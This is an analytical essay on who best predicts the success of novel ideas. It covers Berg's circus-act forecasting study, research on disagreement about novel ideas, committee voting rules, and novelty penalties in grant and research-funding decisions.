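The Nuremberg team could check managers' choices because the projects had already succeeded or failed on Kickstarter. Most earlier experimenters had no such outcomes to compare with a judge's opinion. Justin Berg, who studies creativity at Stanford's business school, collected outcomes for circus acts. *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (Berg, 2016) compares people who make ideas with people who choose among them in creative forecasting, his term for the skill of predicting how a new idea will do with its audience.

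Famous mistakes can't show whether managers or performers are better at forecasting. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn't your boss*, an article about Berg's study, mentions that 12 publishers turned down the first Harry Potter novel. To know whether publishers choose badly, we would also need to know how the other manuscripts they turned down would have sold. Companies hardly ever find out, because an idea that managers reject usually never reaches an audience. Berg avoided this problem by collecting the public's reaction to the acts regardless of what the managers thought of them.

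### Ten videos each

Circus performers usually create the acts and managers decide which ones go into a show, so the two jobs are easier to tell apart than in most companies. Berg worked with Lena Gutschank, an experienced circus artist, and James Tanabe, a former creative director at Cirque du Soleil. The three gathered more than 150 videos of acts from performers around the world, according to Louise Lee's (2016) description of the study for Stanford's business school.

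According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, the forecasters were 177 performers, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs, from 43 countries, along with 150 lay people. Each watched ten videos, drawn at random from 100 that the team had chosen in a pre-test. After each video, they estimated the percentages of the general public who would like it, share it and go to see the performance.

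The outcome measures came from another 13,248 people, who each watched one randomly selected video and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 7. They could also share the video on social media or by email, and give the performers as much as they liked of a small cash bonus they had earned. Giving up real money is better evidence of interest than telling a researcher that one might buy a ticket.

Researchers can't directly subtract an enjoyment rating of 5.2 out of 7 from a forecast of 70 per cent, because the two are on different scales. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, and the errors that writers quote from the study are differences in rank. In one act, a man spins in a large metal ring and gradually turns into a werewolf. Performers and audiences liked it more than managers did. If a manager's forecasts put this act eighth among her ten videos and the audience's response put it second, she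 would have undervalued it by six places.

The audience's ranking is itself uncertain. If viewers were spread evenly across the 100 videos, each video had about 132. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for a 7-point scale, an act's average rating would be accurate to within about a quarter of a point. Two acts averaging 5.0 and 5.1 could easily change places with different viewers. This limits how accurate any forecaster can appear, but it affects performers and managers alike.

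### Performers, managers and lay people

Performers judged other people's acts more accurately than managers did. Berg makes this claim in the abstract specifically about novel acts, which Lee describes as performances that deviated from conventional circus art. The sizes of the gaps come from *Run It By Your Peers*, an excerpt from *Originals* by the organisational psychologist Adam Grant, who was Berg's doctoral adviser. The figure for performers' own acts comes from Grant's Stanford eCorner talk, *Six Ways to Be an Original* (2024).

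| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Peers against managers and lay people, predicting how often viewers would share a video | Peers about twice as accurate |
| Managers against peers, undervaluing a strong, novel act by five places or more | Managers 56 per cent more prone to it |
| Lay people against peers, the same error | Lay people 55 per cent more prone to it |
| Managers against lay people | Managers no better |
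| People with both jobs | Between performers and managers |
| Performers judging their own act | About two places too high out of ten |

Grant doesn't give the scores behind "twice as accurate", so it doesn't necessarily mean half as many mistakes. If the correlation between forecasts and sharing were .20 for peers and .10 for managers, for example, the peers' correlation would be twice as high, but their forecasts would account for only 4 per cent of the variance in sharing. The ratio also applies only to sharing. Grant writes that peers were the most accurate on likes and funding too, without saying by how much. borisgloger's *Who Recognizes the Truly Good Ideas?*, a consultancy's blog post, presents this as a general "hit rate" twice as high as that of managers.

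The 56 per cent is also a ratio, so the managers' actual rate depends on the performers'. If performers seriously undervalued 10 of every 100 strong, novel acts, managers undervalued 15 or 16, and if performers undervalued 40, managers undervalued 62. Comparing these rates with chance gives a rough idea of where the true figures might lie. Someone who ranked ten videos at random would put the audience's favourite five or more places too low half the time, and the second favourite 40 per cent of the time. A rate of 62 per cent would therefore mean that managers did worse than chance on the acts they most needed to notice.

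Serious undervaluing of this kind is a false negative, the rejection of an idea that would have succeeded. A judge can avoid false negatives by rating everything new highly. For example, in a set of two novel hits, three novel flops and five conventional acts that do moderately well, someone who ranks all five novel acts at the top never misses a hit, but would also put three flops on stage. Performers were more accurate than managers on the overall measures as well, so they probably weren't only favoring novelty. However, if novel acts did better than conventional ones on average, favoring novelty would have raised their overall accuracy too.

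The ability to tell novel hits from novel flops would be better evidence of performers' judgement. Berg told the podcast host Matt Abrahams (2021) that some novel acts flopped, that others were the most successful in the study, and that performers forecast those hits better than managers did. He did not say in the interview whether performers also forecast the flops better.

Lay people's poor forecasts are surprising, since their tastes were presumably close to the audience's and each could have asked herself whether she would share the video. Grant's explanation is that test audiences, like managers, look for reasons to reject an idea and compare it too closely with what they already know. One person's taste may also be a poor guide to the public's average taste. If so, a company could get a better forecast by averaging the opinions of many lay people.

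Henrich Greve, the editor of the journal that published the study, gives similar advice in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*. He recommends asking the audience when peers aren't available, and notes that lay people beat managers on one measure of accuracy. But averaging their ratings removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most lay people underrate strong, novel acts, a panel of them will too.

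### Performers' judgements of their own acts

Performers typically ranked their own act about two places higher than the audience did. Managers judged these acts more accurately than the performers who made them, although performers were better than managers at judging other people's acts.

Berg and Grant treat this as overconfidence, a common finding in research on creative people. The contest through which the team collected the videos may also have contributed, since an entrant may be reluctant to predict that her own act will do badly, even if she suspects it. She may also be judging the act as she performs it live, while the audience judged a video. Either would make her forecast wrong even if she weren't vain about her work. Reis and Kunde found that people were less drawn to the familiar option when the creative one was their own idea, and they attributed this to confidence. The circus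 study suggests that some of this confidence is misplaced.

Past success made performers worse at judging other people's acts. Greve suspects overconfidence here as well. Berg's explanation, in Buchanan's *How Incredibly Creative People Come Up With Breakthrough Ideas*, is that performers can learn the wrong lesson from success. Some videos had gone viral even though they did poorly when audience members deliberately compared them with other videos. Their makers had received misleading feedback, and Berg thinks they then looked for features of their own acts when judging other people's.

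The data favour Berg's explanation. Accuracy was lowest among performers who had succeeded with poor acts. If success simply made people overconfident, it should do so whether or not the act deserved its success. This low accuracy after undeserved success would also explain why, according to the abstract, such successes undermined performers' advantage over managers.

### What else separates managers from performers

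Berg attributes the performers' advantage to the kinds of thinking the two jobs involve. Divergent thinking is the search for new connections or combinations, and convergent thinking is the evaluation of possibilities against existing knowledge. Performers do both, because they first think up acts and then decide which to keep. Managers usually see an act after someone else has created it, so they go straight to convergent thinking. Berg warns that relying on convergent thinking alone means relying on the past, and "what will succeed in the future may not resemble what succeeded in the past".

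The field study can't show that the job causes the gap, because Berg couldn't randomly assign people to be managers or performers. Circus managers probably differ from performers in age, income and the kind of shows they know best. People who leave performing may already have been losing interest in new acts. Younger performers may also spend more time watching and sharing videos, and the twofold gap Grant reports is for sharing. Researchers can adjust for differences such as age or years of experience, but only if they have measured them.

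Two of Berg's findings support his account. Most of the managers had once been performers, so they can't have forecast badly merely because they had never made an act. And people with both jobs were more accurate than pure managers but less accurate than pure performers, which fits the idea that currently making acts improves forecasting. But only 42 people had both jobs, and managers who keep performing may be unusual in other ways. It would help to test the same performers before and after some of them became managers, and compare them with those who didn't.

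Berg's evidence gives less support to his broader conclusion, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, that people's ability to forecast the success of new ideas probably declines, or at best stays the same, as they learn more about their field. Performers know far more about the circus than lay people do, and they forecast better. The managers' results could equally mean that the demands of their job cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. Deichmann and colleagues later found that expertise and the decision-making role had opposing effects, which fits this explanation.

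Managers may also be used to answering a harder or different question at work. They have to consider whether an act is safe and affordable, whether the artist can repeat it every night and whether it suits the rest of the show. They may bring these concerns to a forecast about what people will enjoy online. That would make their forecasts worse, but it wouldn't show that their usual choices are bad.

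The forecasters in the circus study worked in 43 countries, and most of them had probably never met the performers they judged. Quartz describes them as Cirque du Soleil staff and advises readers to ask the creator's colleagues. Colleagues may be the creator's friends, or rivals for the same budget, and the study doesn't show how accurate their forecasts would be.

### A few minutes of generating ideas

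Berg followed the field study with a laboratory experiment that randomly assigned participants to roles. Those in the creator role thought up ideas for new products, while those in the manager role described criteria for evaluating new products. Everyone then ranked four product ideas by their expected success with consumers. Berg had already tested the products on consumers, so he knew the correct ranking, and the best product was also highly novel. Lee reports that people in the creator role were significantly more likely to rank it first.

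The blog post by borisgloger describes a series of experiments with more than 1,000 adults but gives no source for its figures. Participants spent six minutes either listing three criteria for a successful product, which put them in the manager role, or coming up with original ideas. The first group had a hit rate of 51 per cent and the second 77 per cent. If a hit means ranking the best of four products first, random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, so the people in the manager role did about twice as well as chance. The gap of 26 percentage points would still be a large effect for a six-minute exercise.

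Because the roles were random, the activity must have caused the difference in rankings, unless it arose by chance. It is less clear how the activity changed people's thinking. The best product was also highly novel, so people who had only become fonder of novelty would have been more likely to get the ranking right. Berg could have distinguished this from better judgement with a second set of products in which the most novel one was the worst. People in the creator role would have spotted that failure more often if their judgement had improved, but would have tended to rank it first if they had only become fonder of novelty.

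Comparing the two groups also cannot show which group's exercise affected its rankings. Generating ideas may have helped people recognize a good one, or listing criteria may have made them rely too much on what usually sells. The study would need a third group that went straight to the ranking, like the control group in Mueller and colleagues' 2014 work.

Berg's abstract exists in two versions, one more confident than the other. In one, the experiment provides "causal evidence" that divergent thinking drives the performers' advantage. In the other, which appears in Baker Retailing Center's *Funded PhD Research*, the advantage "may be tied to" the combination of divergent and convergent thinking in the creator role. The cautious version is closer to what the experiment can support, because Berg randomised a short activity, and applying the result to circuses means assuming that a few minutes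 of listing criteria resembles years of managing.

Grant makes a stronger claim. In Stanford eCorner's clip *Clear Your Mind by Brainstorming* (2017), he says that Berg had managers brainstorm their own ideas for five minutes, which made them "just as good as peers" at judging new ideas. But in Lee's account, the participants were people Berg had assigned to play a role. Such an experiment can show that people playing managers forecast better if they generate ideas instead of listing criteria, but not that experienced managers catch up with performers.

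Grant then goes "a step further" and advises people to brainstorm about something unrelated, so that they don't fall in love with their own ideas on the subject. This may be sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because people thought up new products and then ranked new products. The text accompanying the clip presents brainstorming in a completely different domain as the exercise that helped managers, so readers would mistake Grant's advice for Berg's finding.

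The experiment also relies on a frame of mind carrying over from one task to the next, as did the priming studies that Field and colleagues failed to replicate. The two tasks here are much more alike than naming letters and judging wheelchairs, so an effect is more likely. Dennis's four experiments are more comparable and give reason for caution, because similar exercises made no reliable difference to ratings of a novel product. Dennis asked people to remember solving problems and measured ratings of creativity, whereas Berg had people produce new ideas and measured forecasts. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

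### Online viewers as the standard

Berg's participants forecast how the general public would respond to the acts, so the public's actual response is the right standard for judging their forecasts. It is also a better standard than the opinion of a few psychologists, which Licuanan and colleagues had to rely on. But the acts that get the best response from the public may not be the best acts, or the ones a circus ought to stage.

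Berg's viewers watched a single clip on a screen for free, whereas circus audiences buy tickets and sit through a whole show. An act that depends on danger or on being close to the performer may lose a lot on video, while one with a surprising transformation may lose very little. The forecasters were also asked what share of the public would go to see the act, but viewers' donations from their bonuses measure something slightly different, because someone can admire a performer enough to donate without wanting to spend an evening at the show.

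Live audiences also vary in expertise. *Field study of audience experience in contemporary circus* (2021) divided 349 adults at a festival into three levels of expertise, based on how often they had seen contemporary circus and their own skill at it, to test whether expertise changes how people experience and rate a performance. If it does, a manager whose regular customers know the art well could predict their reactions accurately but still misjudge those of Berg's viewers.

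 The live spectators in *Field study of audience experience in contemporary circus* had at least chosen to attend, which Berg's online viewers had not.

Sharing is the most doubtful measure of an act's quality among the three outcomes. Berg regards some viral videos as poor acts whose success misled the people who made them. Forecasters in his study still earned credit for predicting which videos people would share, and Grant's most striking ratio is about sharing. A person can accurately predict the success of an act she thinks is bad, so a good forecast of sharing isn't proof of good taste.

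An average rating also hides disagreement. An act that half the viewers love and half dislike may get the same average as one everyone finds pleasant, though a circus might well prefer the first.

### Ranking one's own rough ideas

People judged the circus acts after the acts were finished. But creators have to choose earlier, usually alone, which of several rough ideas to develop. In *When silver is gold*, Berg (2019) ran five experiments to test how well they make this choice.

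Participants worked on tasks such as inventing fitness equipment or a way to keep people awake in self-driving cars. They came up with three ideas, ranked them from most to least promising, and developed one into a finished proposal. Experts and consumers rated the proposals for creativity. When people spent only a little time on development, their rankings proved accurate. When they spent longer, the idea they had ranked second tended to become the most creative, according to Walsh (2019) in a report for Stanford's business school.

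Berg's explanation is that people favour concrete ideas, whose merits show early. Independent raters found the second-ranked ideas more abstract than the first-ranked ones. This preference could produce the pattern if, to use invented numbers, a concrete idea scored 5.0 for creativity in rough form and 5.5 after long development, while an abstract one went from 4.0 to 6.0. After a quarter of that development, the concrete idea would still be ahead, at about 5.1 against 4.5. The abstract idea would overtake it by the end, so a person who judged the rough versions would put them in the wrong order.

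This error is different from the one in the circus study. A performer who ranks her act two places too high is wrong about how it compares with other people's work, but she could overrate all her ideas equally and still know which was best. The 2019 participants misranked their own ideas, though they usually put the best one near the top. Rietzschel's students had done worse, choosing ideas that were hardly better than their own average.

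Each participant developed only one idea, so the experiments compare averages across people and can't show how often a person's second idea would have beaten their first. The raters also judged creativity, which Lloyd-Cox and colleagues found people tend to treat as novelty. If abstract ideas become more novel as people develop them, the second-ranked ideas could be rated more creative without being more useful or selling better. Berg's raters included consumers, but he didn't put the finished proposals on sale.

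In one test, people were better at identifying their best idea when Berg asked them "Why is this a good idea?" instead of "How is this a good idea?" before they ranked their ideas. This agrees with the 2014 experiments by Mueller and colleagues, but Berg's participants answered a question about the idea in front of them instead of writing about an unrelated activity, so his result depends less on a mood carrying over between tasks. Berg could also check each ranking against the ratings of the finished ideas, whereas the 2014 experiments had no standard of success.

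"Choose your second-best idea" is not a safe rule, because participants ranked only three or four ideas. With ten or twenty, Berg expects the best idea to be in the top half of the ranking but below the favourite, which is a much vaguer prediction. He advises people to choose a concrete idea if they are short of time, and to develop two ideas, starting with the riskier one, if they have enough time and money.

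### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the circus study or its laboratory experiment. The results of later studies on related questions only partly agree with Berg's.

The Nuremberg experiment is the closest to Berg's study in method, since it also scored choices against a real outcome. In both studies, the professionals had no advantage over the public. But responsibility for the outcome improved managers' choices in the Nuremberg experiment, whereas according to Berg's account, a role focused on selection should have made them worse.

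Creators don't always favour novelty, either. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an analysis of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a website where users alter and combine one another's pictures. Users preferred to rework simpler and less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular results. In judging other creators' work, they made much the same mistake as the circus managers. But they may not have been trying to predict popularity, and a simple image may just be easier to work with. The users who chose novel images may also have been more skilled, which would make novelty look more rewarding than it was.

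Berg has also studied how well people carry out an idea once it has been chosen. He told Abrahams about a study he did with Alisa Yu, in which Hollywood films were more creative on average when the director had also written the story or screenplay. In an accompanying experiment, people who took over a mature idea from someone else had too little chance to develop a sense of ownership or a clear vision for it. This is another reason not to separate creating from managing too sharply, but a manager who can't make a film may still be able to predict which one will sell.

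If companies let peers choose, they may get different ideas to choose from. *The Creativity Contest* (2021) reports an experiment on contests for employees' ideas, in which the researchers varied the number of prizes and whether peers or managers judged the entries. The type of judge significantly affected the outcomes, which included the number of participants and the quality of their ideas. Berg's study doesn't measure how the choice of judge affects what people submit, because the circus performers had already made their acts when he asked for forecasts.

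## Disagreement about novel ideas and how it is read as risk

Berg's average ratings don't show how much viewers disagreed about each circus act. In 2024 the management researchers Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot published five studies of this kind of disagreement in *Nature Human Behaviour*, titled *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas*. Four of them used business pitches, films, abstract art and sandwiches, and the fifth tested willingness to invest. Johnson and Proudfoot propose that the more novel an idea is, the more people disagree about its value, and that onlookers take the disagreement as a sign of risk and withdraw their support. A novel idea could therefore lose support even if none of its judges disliked novelty, whereas the bias that Mueller and colleagues proposed is a dislike of novelty.

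### Pitches, films and sandwiches

Johnson and Proudfoot collected 1,088 pitches from 12 seasons of *Shark Tank*, an American television programme in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. According to Erman Misirlisoy's *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, 1,927 people recruited online rated how unusual, unique or unfamiliar the pitches were on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 1,000 people then judged the value of the 250 most novel and 250 least novel pitches. Their judgements of the most novel pitches were 7.28 per cent more variable.

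Different people rated novelty and value, so one rater's confusion about a pitch couldn't by itself produce the link between the two. But the researchers left out the 588 pitches in the middle, so the difference between a typical pitch and a slightly more novel one is probably smaller than 7 per cent.

The film study used 523 audience evaluations of films that premiered at the Sundance Film Festival between 2015 and 2022, according to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*. Opinions varied more about films in sections that favour unconventional work, such as NEXT and Midnight, than about films in traditional sections such as US Narrative. Johnson notes that the audience included critics and industry insiders, and concludes that even experts disagree about new things. But a festival section is only a rough measure of novelty, since a Midnight film may divide its audience because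 it is violent rather than because it is new.

In the sandwich study, hospitality workers who estimated how well 40 sandwiches would sell disagreed more about the unusual ones. Johnson and Proudfoot asked some workers instead how successful the sandwiches would be at "a restaurant specializing in sandwiches no one has tried before", and these workers disagreed more about the conventional ones.

Johnson told James Swift, in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, that the average effect across the studies was d = 0.63, which means that about three-quarters of the novel ideas divided people more than the average familiar idea did. This is consistent with the smaller-sounding figure of 7.28 per cent, because d here compares the difference in spread with how much the spread varies from one idea to another. If most ideas divide people about equally, a slightly wider spread can produce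 a fairly large d.

People also rated the novel ideas as slightly less useful on average. Johnson thinks this makes the result more impressive, because the spread of a set of numbers usually grows with their average. That is true of incomes, which have no upper limit, but ratings do have one. If a familiar idea averages 6 out of 7, nobody can have rated it more than one point above its average, while an idea that averages 5 can be rated up to two points above. Some of the extra disagreement about novel ideas could therefore come from their lower averages.

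### Judges with different reference points

Johnson and Proudfoot propose that people judge a thing by comparing it with something they already know, called a reference point. Judges mostly use the same reference point for a familiar idea, but a new idea has no obvious one, so each judge relies on her own knowledge and tastes, and their verdicts differ.

As an American army officer in Afghanistan, Johnson proposed that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles and look for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, and others told him he wouldn't survive two weeks. He thinks the sceptics were relying on their experience of Iraq, where searching from vehicles had worked better. In *Why We Reject New Ideas* (Nautilus, 2024), he also cites an experiment by the psychologist Tom Gilovich, who asked people whether the United States should intervene in an invented country. Those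 who had first read about the Second World War supported intervention more than those who had read about Vietnam.

The reversal in the sandwich study is the best evidence for this explanation. The sandwiches were the same in both versions and only the imagined restaurant differed, so strong-tasting ingredients alone can't explain the reversal. The second question is strange, however. A plain ham sandwich might fail in the second restaurant because it doesn't belong there, or sell well because some customers want something safe. The result suggests that people disagree about things that don't fit their setting, and new ideas are only one example.

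Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found an exception to this pattern. Reviewers disagreed about equally over novel and conventional scientific manuscripts, with novelty measured by how unusual the combinations of journals in the reference lists were. One reason may be that reviewers in the same field choose similar comparisons because they have similar training. They also read finished research with results, while viewers of *Shark Tank* have to guess whether a business will work. Or the reference lists may not capture the kind of novelty that divides people.

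### Investors who see mixed reviews

In the last study, 401 investors said whether they would invest in a product after seeing a graph of how experts and colleagues supposedly valued it. The average was the same in every graph, but the reviewers mostly agreed in some and were far apart in others. Misirlisoy reports that investors were 18 per cent more likely to invest when the reviewers agreed, and that they took disagreement as a sign of risk. If that is a relative difference and, for example, half of the investors backed the product when reviewers disagreed, 59 per cent backed it when they agreed.

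The investors stated an intention, with no money at stake, but because the researchers changed only the spread of the reviews, the spread must have caused the difference. The decision-makers who marked down the password pill in 2018 also relied on other people's opinions. But they were reacting to poor funding, which is at least unfavourable news, whereas a spread of opinions around the same average contains as much praise as criticism.

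### The same average under different rules

Disagreement can also get an idea rejected before any onlooker interprets that disagreement, because committees have rules for combining their members' opinions. Suppose three judges independently rate a novel idea and a familiar one from 1 to 7. Ratings of each idea follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the novel idea and 0.8 for the familiar one.

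If the committee accepts only ideas that every judge rates at least 4, each rating can be at most one point below the average. For the novel idea, one point is 0.67 standard deviations, so each judge gives it at least 4 with a probability of 0.7475, and all three do with a probability of 0.7475³, or 42 per cent. For the familiar idea, one point is 1.25 standard deviations, and the probability that all three do is 0.8944³, or 72 per cent. The table includes some other rules.

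| Rule for accepting an idea | Novel idea passes | Familiar idea passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge gives at least 4 | 42% | 72% |
| The average is at least 4.5 | 72% | 86% |
| The average is at least 5 | 50% | 50% |
| The average is at least 5.5 | 28% | 14% |
| At least one judge gives 6 or more | 58% | 28% |

The judges' opinions are the same in every row, so the committee's rule alone can determine which idea wins. Even averaging favours the familiar idea when the bar is low and the novel one when the bar is high, because a novel idea's average is more likely to be unusually good or unusually bad.

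The invented spreads differ much more than the ones Johnson and Proudfoot measured. If their 7.28 per cent difference refers to the standard deviation, and a familiar pitch has a spread of 1.5, a novel pitch has a spread of about 1.6. Under the unanimity rule, the familiar pitch would then pass 42 per cent of the time and the novel one 39 per cent. If the novel pitch also averaged 0.2 points lower, its chance would drop to 33 per cent. Extra disagreement of this size therefore lowers the novel pitch's chance less than a small reduction in its average does, and such reductions do occur. *Greater variability in judgements of the value of novel ideas* reports lower averages for novel ideas, and *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* reports that evaluators discounted novel research proposals relative to their merit.

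The calculation also assumes that people vote the same way under every rule. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson decided it was missing too many successful companies, so it let a single committee member's vote trigger an investment. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses this case to introduce an explanation of why a new voting threshold may not have the intended effect. For example, a partner may become more cautious when her vote alone commits the firm's money.

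### When disagreement is a good reason for caution

Johnson regards mixed reviews as an ambiguous signal that people wrongly treat as a bad one. But an investor who trusts mixed reviews less may be reasoning well, because the average of three ratings is less precise when the ratings are far apart. With the spreads in the example, the average's standard error is 0.87 points for the novel idea and 0.46 for the familiar one. The novel idea would need eleven judges to match the precision the familiar one gets from three.

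Suppose the investor also knows that the true value of such ideas averages 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If three judges give an idea an average rating of 5, it is probably good, but its judges were probably also somewhat generous. The less precise the average, the further she should move her estimate back towards 3.5. By the standard calculation, her estimate is 4.7 for the familiar idea and 4.4 for the novel one. She therefore prefers the familiar idea, even though she neither fears risk nor dislikes novelty.

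The same reasoning favours the novel idea when the reviews are poor. If both ideas average 2, the best estimates are 2.3 for the familiar idea and 2.6 for the novel one, because the novel idea's low average is more likely to reflect bad luck. Researchers could test whether investors reason this way by repeating the investor study with low average ratings. Investors who were allowing for imprecision would then prefer the product with mixed reviews, while those who simply disliked disagreement would still avoid it.

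People who see reviewers disagree about an idea may also be right to suspect that some reviewers have noticed a real danger. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) had grant reviewers score mock comments on research proposals, and varied the risks and weaknesses that the comments mentioned. The risks influenced scores more than the proposals' strengths did, and accounted for some of the variation between reviewers.

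Whether disagreement about an idea should put an evaluator off depends on what she can gain. Someone who buys one machine for a factory needs it to work. A venture capital firm can lose only what it puts into a company but can earn many times that amount, so it may want the ideas that people disagree about. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms, and 35 responded. For companies at the earliest stage, 60 per cent of these firms let a single enthusiastic partner approve an investment, and another 30 per cent did so if nobody vetoed it. For later stages, most of the same firms required a majority or a consensus.

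Their model explains this by how companies' qualities are distributed. If two people's heights add up to four metres, both are probably about two metres tall, but if their wealth adds up to 100 million dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. This is because wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate a total. If the strengths of young companies behave like wealth, an outstanding company will usually have one extraordinary strength and several ordinary or weak features. A partner who understands that strength will be enthusiastic, and her colleagues will be unimpressed.

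In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, a firm that relies on champions has a 55.7 per cent chance of finding at least one company that returns ten times the investment. The chance is 20.2 per cent with majority voting and 15 per cent if the partners must be unanimous. These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, so they don't measure how real firms perform. The champion rule's advantage disappears if the strengths are distributed like height, and can disappear if partners champion pet projects. The later version of the paper, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues' *Catching outliers*, likewise recommends the rule only when the values of projects are heavy-tailed enough.

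### Whether divisive ideas do better

Researchers can test these arguments by tracking what happens to divisive ideas. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, did this with 2,650 young companies in 67 competitions. At least three judges scored each company from 1 to 7, and Gius measured disagreement as the standard deviation of their scores. Among companies with the same average score, those with 20 per cent more disagreement later raised about a third more funding. They also had a slightly higher chance of reaching a million dollars in yearly revenue and of a sale or stock market listing, as forecast by the data company PitchBook.

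Companies with unusual descriptions divided the judges more, as Johnson and Proudfoot would expect. Among the less distinctive half of companies, disagreement still predicted funding, but it no longer predicted revenue or whether a company would be sold or go public. Gius suggests that investors who use the champion rule will fund any company that divides opinion, whether or not the disagreement is a sign of later success. Funding is therefore a weak measure of success here.

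Divisive companies weren't more likely to close down, but Gius goes too far in taking this as evidence that disagreement doesn't indicate risk. Gius had outcomes only for companies listed in either of two commercial databases (1,060 in one and 742 in the other), and companies that failed early and quietly may never have been listed. The study is also observational, so it can't show that judges' disagreement has anything to do with why a company succeeds.

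Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found much less value in disagreement among the reviewers of 10,625 papers that a large computer-science conference had rejected. Wang compared ways the conference could have chosen papers if it had accepted 10 per cent more, judging each method by the later citations of the papers it chose. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat a lottery by 6.6 percentile points. Choosing the most divisive papers beat it by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the lottery.

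These results are compatible with Gius's, because Wang didn't examine novel papers separately and Gius found that disagreement mattered mainly for distinctive companies. Percentiles also understate extreme success, since a paper with 10,000 citations may rank only slightly above one with 500. Occasionally finding an exceptional paper would therefore do little to raise a rule's score, and Wang acknowledges that the analysis doesn't settle how the rules perform at that extreme. Citations were also available for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers.

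Johnson advises organisations to agree on good criteria and have everyone use them. But the judges in Gius's competitions already had a detailed scoring guide, with 24 items in most cases, and 62 per cent of the variation in scores still came from judges disagreeing about the same company. More information about the companies seems to have helped more. Scores for the same company were about 20 per cent closer together in later rounds, after founders had been able to revise their applications in response to the judges' comments. The change was the same in competitions where completely new judges took over, so it probably came from clearer applications and not from judges learning each other's opinions.

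## Professional evaluators of grants, papers and company projects

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online, who rated ideas they would probably never think about again. Professional evaluators know their field, and their decisions affect colleagues and sometimes themselves. Researchers can rarely make them write an essay or watch a horror film before work, so they usually study decisions the evaluators make anyway, comparing novel submissions with less novel ones.

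### Novelty as a count of new combinations

Researchers calculate the novelty of submissions because asking people to rate thousands of them would be slow. The usual method treats a new idea as a new combination of old ones. A proposal with n keywords contains n(n − 1)/2 keyword pairs, and its novelty is the share of those pairs that no earlier work contains. A hypothetical proposal with the keywords "thyroid", "sleep", "smartphone" and "zebrafish" has six pairs. If earlier articles contain four of them, its novelty is 2/6, or 0.33. Other researchers use reference lists instead of keywords, and count a paper as novel if it cites journals that other papers seldom cite together.

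These scores can differ a lot from the novelty that a judge perceives. A proposal to show that a common drug causes the disease it is supposed to treat would surprise any reviewer, but the pairing of drug and disease would add nothing to the proposal's score, because thousands of articles already mention them together. A routine project with an odd mix of topics would get a high score.

### Grant proposals at a medical school

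For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues helped run a real grant competition at an American medical school. An open call for ideas on diseases of the hormone system drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at a later round of grants worth $1 million in total.

The judges were 142 members of the medical school's faculty, who had published an average of about 100 papers each. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research", without knowing who had written them. A librarian gave every proposal keywords from the official list for medical articles, and the researchers searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for each pair of keywords.

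After the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and between evaluators, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores. Scores rose slightly with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty.

This result depends heavily on the adjustments. In the raw data, the correlation between novelty and score was only −.03, or about a quarter of a point between the least and most novel proposals. The tenfold larger estimate comes from the 689 of 2,130 scores for which the researchers had full information about the author and the proposal. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover only about 50 proposals. The model adjusts for the author's publications and citations, the text's length and topics, and several other features, which is a lot of variables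 for 50 proposals. In the same model, having an introductory section adds 1.85 points and each figure subtracts 1.12. Those effects are hard to believe, so the size of the novelty penalty is also somewhat doubtful. However, the researchers report that adding further controls left the estimate roughly unchanged.

Randomly assigning evaluators to proposals doesn't show whether the lower scores reflected bias, because it determined who read a proposal and not how novel the proposal was. Nobody knew the proposals' true merit either. The researchers acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have had worse prospects, in which case the evaluators were right to score them lower.

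Random assignment does allow a firm conclusion about expertise. Evaluators whose publications were furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. The researchers suggest that everyone can see a proposal's merits but experts notice more of its faults.

### Panels at an engineering firm

Unlike the medical school's evaluators, company panels face the consequences of the projects they approve. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) examined all 556 applications for research money that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Eight panels of senior managers and distinguished engineers decided how much of the requested money each project would get. They fully funded 44 per cent of the projects, rejected 23 per cent and partly funded the rest.

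The researchers again counted new pairs of keywords, but compared them with the skills that 3,131 employees had listed in the firm's internal directory. A project therefore qualified as novel if it combined kinds of expertise that the firm had not combined before, even if competitors had been combining them for years.

Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to projects of intermediate novelty. The share peaked at a novelty score of 0.256, slightly above the average of 0.23, though the interval for the peak runs from 0.13 to 0.37. The 39 per cent of projects above the peak usually lost little. By the published coefficients, a project at the 90th percentile of novelty (0.38) would get about 7 percentage points less of its request than one at the peak, and a project at the 25th percentile (0.14) would get about 6 points less. The actual differences would be smaller, because the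 model doesn't keep its predictions between 0 and 100 per cent. The loss is severe only for the few most novel projects, reaching about 26 points at a score of 0.5.

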